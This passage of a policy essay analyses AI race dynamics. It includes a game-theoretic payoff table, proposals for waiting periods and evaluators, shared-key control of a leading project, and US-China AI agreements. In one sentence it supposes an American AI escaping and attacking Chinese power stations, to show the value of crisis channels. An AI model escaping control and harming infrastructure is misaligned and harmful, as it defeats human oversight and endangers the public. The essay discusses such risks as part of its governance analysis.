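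If both keep to the limits, each gets 60. If both race, each gets 30, because either may lose and their haste makes a catastrophe more likely. If only one races and there is a window, the racer gets 70 and the other gets 0. If only one races and there is no window, the racer gets 50 and the other gets 40, since the racer wins some customers but loses the benefits of cooperation. The table shows A's average payoff.

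| What the rivals do | 10% chance of a window | 40% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the limits | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A races, B keeps to the limits | 52 | 58 | 64 |
| A keeps to the limits, B races | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Both race | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the chance of a window is 10%, A should keep to the limits whatever B does, but if it is 70%, A should race whatever B does. B is in the same position, so at 70% both race, and each gets half of what it would have got under the agreement.

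When the chance is between 25% and 50%, A should do whatever it expects B to do. At 40%, it should keep to the limits only if it is more than 75% sure that B will. Giving each of the six premises an 80% chance produced an overall chance of 26%, just inside this range. Two governments that took the argument seriously without being convinced might therefore agree on limits if each could check what the other did.

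If the chance of a window is above 50%, A would gain by cheating even if it were certain that B would keep its word, so trust isn't enough. The agreement then needs a way to detect cheating early. Suppose B starts racing as soon as it catches A, which reduces A's payoff to 30. At a 70% chance of a window, A does better by keeping to the limits if the chance of early detection is above about 12%.

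That low figure assumes that winning is worth only 70 to the racer. If it were worth 100, racing against a rival that kept its word would become worthwhile at a 20% chance of a window. At a 70% chance, the agreement would need to catch cheats early about 45% of the time. The rivals may also disagree about how likely a window is. If A thinks the chance is 10% and B thinks it is 70%, A will keep to the limits and B will race unless something deters it.

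### Limits on automated research

In July 2026, 1,171 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that such an agreement would need. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It notes that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

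John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That could make a difference in the middle column of the table, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan in September. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading company. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

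The evaluators would have to catch cheats. Amodei compares them to supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank staff. They would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. That could reveal a hidden acceleration much sooner than tests of public models would, but only if the evaluators could see everything relevant. Thezvi doubts they can at present. He also expects that a determined company could satisfy the law with risk reports that revealed little.

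Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, which would limit automated research more directly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because the company can continue its research with its previous best model, which is only slightly worse.

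This is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström dismisses even the smaller step that Anthropic has taken. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

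The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. A longer wait would still have a loophole. Tech Trenches points out that alignment, security and safety research are exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. A better way to debug training code, for example, could serve both safety and capability. An evaluator would have to judge such cases quickly and without relying on Anthropic's labels.

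### Sharing control

Limits on research leave each company in charge of its own AI. A stricter arrangement would give several parties joint control of the leading project. Suppose five governments each hold a digital key, and four keys are needed to use the project's AI outside its data centre. No government could then launch a decisive action alone, and the members would have less reason to sabotage the project. But they might take months to agree, while a rival outside the project kept working.

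A project run only by democracies would leave China with much the same fear of domination. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It proposes that a body with wider legitimacy certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, with the United Nations working alongside regional organisations and independent assessors. It also calls on the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major leap in capability. Verification experts have decades of experience with nuclear weapons, but improvements in software are harder to count than missiles.

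OpenAI has proposed that companies accept shared limits without sharing ownership. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence in a memo on 30 November. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. They would also need a way to measure intelligence well beyond the human level, which could be harder than checking whether a company had waited 60 days.

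Critics distrust the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because only large companies can afford to comply with the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Slower progress could help preserve that lead, which is a reason to let someone else set the limits but doesn't show that limits are unnecessary.

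Others think the plan is too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would be simpler to state than a speed limit, but inspectors would still have to find violations. Ya Libnan noted that the United States had no new AI law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. If the acceleration arrives as quickly as some forecasts suggest, the time lawmakers need could be as serious an obstacle as the content of the law.

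### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

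Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting on 19 November, he said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

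These agreements could prevent some accidents. If an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese power stations, a direct channel might help persuade China that the attack was not deliberate. Such assurances might be less convincing during an acceleration, when a leader taking decisive action could use the same channel to claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. The promise about military decisions would slow some attacks but wouldn't stop a president from ordering one.

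None of the measures limits automated research or lets either country inspect the other's projects. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, though he accepted that its risks needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. A country that is behind has more to gain from limits on the leader, so Xi's position could reflect either concern about safety or China's place in the race.

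### A lead as bargaining power

A leader could use its advantage to negotiate instead of attacking. Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI partly because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. The rival would then have to choose between an agreement and a race it would probably lose.

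The AI Futures Project would instead use the lead to seek an international slowdown. Lifland recommends first pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an agreement such as Plan A in the scenario *AI 2040*. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would fall back on Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down.

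A pause during the talks would use up some of the lead. If the United States is seven months ahead and stops for four months while China continues at full speed, its lead shrinks to three months. China might also drag out the talks to catch up. To avoid this, the United States could announce in advance how long it would wait and what inspections it would accept as proof that China had slowed down too.

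China might not be able to continue at full speed alone. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that American companies could slow the frontier without losing their lead if foreign models depend heavily on what becomes public through American models. If half of China's progress comes from copying new American models, China would advance by only two months' worth during a four-month pause, and the American lead would shrink from seven months to five. mtslive acknowledges that this is speculation and asks for measurements of how much foreign developers rely on American models. Thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, particularly if China had to advance the frontier by itself.

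The United States could offer to relax its chip export controls in return for inspections, but the controls are already a source of conflict. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The United States would give up part of its lead by relaxing the controls, but China would have less reason to accept an agreement that left them in place.

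An agreement could leave both sides better off even if the leader would probably win the race. On the scale of the decision table, suppose racing would give the leader 50 and its rival 10 on average. Under an agreement that produces 120 in total, the leader could take 70 and the rival 50. But much of the rival's share might be promises, such as future access to new medicines or a say in how the leader uses its AI. If the leader continued its research under the agreement, it might become strong enough to break those promises without fear of punishment.

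The leader could make its promises more believable by delivering part of the rival's share at the start. It could let foreign inspectors into its data centres, hand over some of its chips, or require the rival's consent for certain uses of its own AI. Each concession would give the rival more reason to sign, but would weaken the leader's position if the agreement later collapsed.
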